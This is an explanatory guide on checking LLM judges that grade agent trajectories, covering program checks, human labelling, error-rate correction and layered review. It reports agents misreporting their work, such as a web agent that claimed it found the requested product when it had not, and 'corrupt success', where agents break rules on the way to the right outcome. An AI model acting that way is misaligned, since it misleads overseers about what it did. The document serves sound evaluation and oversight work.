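A developer should start by identifying the decision that depends on the judge's verdicts. Deciding whether to launch an agent requires an accurate success rate, but picking one of eight attempts requires only a good ordering, so a judge that is equally lenient with all eight can still choose well. Writing down the consequences of each kind of error also helps. In the train-ticket example, a false pass leaves the user with a ticket they can't return. If the agent tries again after a false fail, it may buy a second ticket.

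### Using program checks first

A program should settle whatever it can read directly, such as whether a booking exists, what it cost and whether the fare allows refunds. But program checks also need testing against people's verdicts, as AgentRewardBench shows. Six experts on web agents labelled each trajectory for success, unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and repetitive loops, and they discussed their disagreements. Lù and colleagues then compared three measures of success on tasks from WebArena:

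| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success rate, and the rules understated it. Both ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead. The judge's figure was 19 points too high for Qwen but only 8 for GPT-4o.

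An agent's own account can cause such errors. In one case, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. The rules' errors often came from requiring exact wording, as with the answer about Acadia. A developer can usually trust a program's "fail" when it concerns a fact such as the fare code, but a person should check it when it concerns the wording of an answer.

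A program that checks only the final result can also be too lenient. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes "corrupt success", in which the agent reaches the right outcome but breaks the rules on the way. When such attempts no longer counted as successes, the success rate of a GPT-5 agent serving retail customers fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral agent's rate fell from 68% to 16%. A model judge identified the violations, and people confirmed 89.3% of a sample of 150 assessments, so the lower rates are approximate.

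### Matching the format to the use

What remains after the program checks needs a judge. This table suggests a format for five common uses:

| Use | Suitable format | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking many candidates | A continuous score, from a scalar model or from a language model's token probabilities | Few ties | One overrated failure can beat every good attempt |
| Reporting a success rate | Program checks and a short checklist in which every item must hold | The same rule applies to every attempt | The judge's errors shift the rate |
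| Diagnosing faults | Item verdicts with step references, and a justification that lists every fault | Points to the step, and can include faults nobody foresaw | A convincing but wrong explanation |
| Reviewing a harmful action | A program rule that pauses the action, a reasoning judge and a person's approval | The judge can consider the context before the action happens | One false pass can do permanent damage |
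| Supplying a training reward | Program checks, with grouped checklist items for detail | Checked facts are harder to exploit than a judge's opinion | The agent learns to satisfy the items without doing the task |

Yes-or-no items work best for requirements that someone can verify objectively. The rubric needs grades for qualities that come in degrees, such as the clarity of a report.

It makes sense to try a simple version of the chosen format first. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods, each with five models, on 931 labelled trajectories of phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The simplest method gave the judge the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots, and asked for a verdict with reasons. None of the more elaborate methods was significantly more accurate with any of the models. With GPT-5-mini,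 the simple method used 3,500 tokens per trajectory, while the method closest to it in accuracy used 21,900.

One of the weaker methods resembled a checklist. A model split the instruction into subgoals, and the judge checked each one against a few screenshots at a time. This method judged 78–84% of trajectories correctly, compared with 85–91% for the simple method. The difference may come from the judge's limited view of the screenshots or from poor subgoals, so it does not show that checklists are worse in general. But a developer should keep a checklist written by a model only if it is more accurate than a plain prompt on labelled attempts.

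### Labelling a sample by hand

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for this step. It measures which of two conflicting values an agent favours rather than whether the agent succeeds, but the judge's work is similar. The judge reads a trajectory and scores each rubric item 0, 1 or 2, for no, partial or clear support.

The researchers drew a stratified sample of 100 trajectories covering different value systems, model families, agent software, difficulty levels and ranges of the judge's scores. Three psychologists practised on a separate batch, then scored the sample independently with the same fixed rubric. They noted the evidence for every score and did not see the judge's scores or the name of the agent's model.

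The judge gave the same score as the experts on 91.8% of 1,080 items, and almost all the other scores were one level apart. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave a 2, for full success, and the experts gave a 1, for partial success. In 92 of the 100 cases, the judge and the experts agreed on which value the agent favoured overall.

Some of this leniency may come from a difference in instructions. The experts had to give the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, but the judge's prompt has no such rule. A developer who finds the same pattern should give the judge and the experts the same instructions and measure again before replacing the model.

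Other studies show several ways in which agreement figures can mislead:

- **What the annotators see.** In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories using exactly the information that the judge had. This tests how well the judge reads the evidence, but people and judge can both miss a failure that the record doesn't show. To measure real success, annotators also need access to the website or database.
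- **Unclear cases.** *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports κ values of 0.84 to 0.92 between people and a judge, but it counts every case that people found ambiguous as agreement. It is safer to report these cases separately.
- **Many items from few attempts.** In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, experts checked 1,152 item verdicts from only 12 attempts. One misread workbook could make dozens of those verdicts wrong, so they contain much less information than 1,152 separate attempts would.
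- **A single annotator.** In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge of phone agents agreed with people on 97.0% of task verdicts. Only one person labelled each trajectory, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

The way a developer picks attempts for labelling can also distort the error rates. Suppose a judge passes 900 attempts and fails 100, and people label 50 from each group. They find real failures in 5 of the 50 passes and 40 of the 50 fails. In the sample, the judge passed 5 of the 45 real failures, a false-pass rate of 11%. But each labelled pass represents 18 attempts, and each labelled fail represents only 2. Across all 1,000 attempts, the judge therefore passed about 90 real failures and caught about 80, so its false-pass rate is about 53%.

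A developer should also hold back some labelled attempts while improving the judge's prompt, because testing a prompt on the examples used to tune it will overstate how well it works. Lù and colleagues used 196 trajectories for development and 1,106 for testing.

### Measuring the errors that matter

Error rates estimated from small samples are very uncertain. If a judge passes 10 of 50 failed attempts, its false-pass rate is probably somewhere between 11% and 33%. If it catches all 50 harmful actions in a test, it may still miss as many as 6% in use.

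Which measure to use depends on the decision. Wang and colleagues compared 30 combinations of method and model. The combinations with higher balanced accuracy ranked the agents more like people did (a rank correlation of 0.87) and estimated success rates more accurately. Precision was unrelated to ranking quality.

When a judge is used for training, false passes may do more harm than false failures. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with each of two judges, both 88.8% accurate. At its best point in training, the agent completed 42.6% of the easier tasks with the judge that had 93.7% precision and 39.9% with the one that had 80.2%. But by the end of training the two agents did equally well on the full set of tasks, so this evidence is weak.

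A developer who combines judges can require more of them to agree, which reduces wrong acceptances but rejects more successful attempts. When Wang and colleagues accepted an attempt if at least three of their six methods judged it successful, precision (the share of accepted attempts that were successful) was 90.0% and recall (the share of successful attempts that were accepted) was 93.3%. When they required five to agree, precision rose to 95.1% but recall fell to 67.4%.

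Reading the errors is also useful, since different errors may need different remedies. Judges using GPT-5-mini often relied on the last screenshot and missed an earlier success, and providing more screenshots can help with this. Judges using Qwen2.5-VL often overlooked a condition in the request, such as finding the *nearest* car park. A separate checklist item for each condition might help. The stability tests described earlier can show whether an error comes from noise, order or wording.

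### Correcting a reported success rate

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can use a simple formula to correct the success rate calculated from the judge's verdicts. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose a judge passes 92% of true successes and rejects 80% of true failures. If s is the true success rate, the judge's pass rate will be:

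pass rate = 0.92 · s + 0.20 · (1 − s)

Solving for s gives:

s = (pass rate + 0.80 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.80 − 1)

If the judge passes 60% of new attempts, the corrected success rate is 0.40 / 0.72 = 55.6%. The denominator, 0.72, is Youden's J, which also shrinks the measured gap between two agents.

The same judge can be too generous to one agent and too harsh on another:

| True success rate | Attempts the judge passes | Passes that are genuine |
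|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34.4% | 53% |
| 55.6% | 60.0% | 85% |
| 90% | 84.8% | 98% |

This judge overstates the success rate when the true rate is below 71% and understates it above that. The last column matters to anyone who acts on individual verdicts. When 20% of attempts succeed, only 53% of the attempts the judge passes are actual successes, so a developer who collected the passed attempts as training examples would get almost as many failures as successes.

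The corrected rate is only as certain as the measured error rates. Suppose the developer measured q₁ = 0.92 on m₁ successful attempts and q₀ = 0.80 on m₀ failed ones, and the judge then passed a share p of n new attempts. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + s² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − s)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

With the small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% confidence intervals are:

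| Labelled attempts | New attempts judged | Interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes and 50 failures | 500 | 44–67% |
| 50 successes and 50 failures | No limit | 46–65% |
| 200 successes and 200 failures | 500 | 48–63% |

Ignoring the judge's errors would give an estimate of 60%, with an interval of 56–64%. This interval is much narrower only because it leaves out the uncertainty about the judge. Adding labels narrows the corrected interval, while running the judge on more attempts barely changes it. When the agent usually fails, the labels should go mainly to failures. At a true success rate of 20%, the formula gives the narrowest interval with about six labelled failures for every labelled success.

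For a single report, a developer may not need the judge. Labelling 100 random new attempts by hand would give an interval of about 10 points either way, slightly narrower than the one in the first row of the table. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons of chatbots, and none was accurate enough to improve on the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on an easier benchmark.

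Another method, PPI++, combines both sources. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula:

estimate = success rate in the labelled sample + λ · (pass rate on the new attempts − pass rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ is larger for a more accurate judge and falls towards zero for a poor one. Suppose 53 of 100 random attempts succeeded, and the judge passed 57 of the same 100 and 60% of another 500. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 0.53 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 54.8%. Its uncertainty is about 7 points either way, which is less than with the human labels alone or the corrected judge alone. The labelled attempts must resemble the new ones. If they come from an earlier period when the agent succeeded more or less often, the first formula is safer, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed.

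### Comparing two agents

The judge's error rates often differ between agents, and a correction can then make a comparison worse. Fiedler tested this on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at telling Qwen's correct answers from its incorrect ones (J = 0.38) and barely better than chance with Gemma's (J = 0.09).

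| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| First formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts gave the worse model the higher score. The shared correction divided this gap by a J of about 0.38, which made it nearly three times as large. The PPI++ estimates put the better model ahead but overstated its lead.

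These were answers to questions, not trajectories, but the judge in AgentRewardBench was also much more lenient with one agent than another. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. If J is low or clearly differs between models, the developer should make a weaker claim or improve the judge rather than pick the estimate that looks best.

### When to label again

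If the judge changes but the agent doesn't, the human labels are still valid, so the developer can run the new judge on the stored trajectories. *MBABench-2.0* reports that scores fell by an average of 1.9 points out of 100 after a switch to a judge built on a stronger model. When the same judge graded an attempt repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the switch would be hard to notice in one attempt, but it would lower an agent's average.

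If the agent or the kind of task changes, the developer needs to label new attempts. Labeling a small random sample every month can also reveal gradual changes. Attempts reviewed because of a high or borderline score belong in a separate group, since they are not typical.

### A combined design

When a wrong verdict would be expensive, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence:

1. A program checks the facts it can read and lists every payment, deletion and outgoing message.
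2. A judge decides each checklist item separately, naming the step that supports each verdict.
3. A different model reads the request and the trajectory, writes a short justification that lists any faults, and gives an overall verdict. It does not see the item verdicts.
4. A person reviews the attempt if these results disagree. People also review a random sample of the attempts on which they agree.

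Agent-ValueBench uses a similar format for the second step, but its judge writes the score for each item before the supporting steps and a one-sentence reason. The judge then gives an overall verdict, and software calculates the final score. Dong and colleagues did not test putting the evidence first, which would suit the audit record described earlier.

For the train-ticket task, the design might produce these results:

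| Attempt | Program | Checklist | Overall verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket | Fail: fare code | Pass: the judge relied on a general notice about refunds | Pass | A person reviews it and finds the fault |
| Two refundable tickets | Pass, but lists two payments | Pass: no item mentions extra tickets | Fail: bought two tickets | A person reviews it and finds the fault |
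| Correct ticket, receipt sent | Pass | Fail: the judge missed the email | Pass | A person reviews it and corrects the false fail |
| Correct ticket, receipt sent | Pass | Pass | Pass | Accepted, unless the random sample includes it |

The design requires a second model and some human time, and the two judges can still make the same mistakes. In the phone-agent tests by Wang and colleagues, 17 failed attempts were each misjudged by at least four of five methods, with both GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL.

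AI judges are particularly weak at detecting unwanted actions. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether web agents had taken actions with possible side effects, only about 7% of its warnings were correct, and it missed between 24% and 68% of the real cases, depending on what it could see of the page. Newer models may do better, but a list of payments and messages recorded by a program is more dependable for the actions it covers. The list won't show other unwanted actions, such as typing the user's passport number into an unrelated website, unless the program is set up to record them too.

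An attempt can also pass all three checks when they test the wrong requirement. Suppose the user wanted the money back, but the railway refunds this fare only as a voucher. The fare is marked "refundable" in the booking record, the checklist item is met, and the second model flags no problem. Someone would review this attempt only if it was in the random sample.

All these checks happen after the agent has paid. To prevent a bad purchase, the software has to check the fare code and price before paying, and ask the user if either is unclear.
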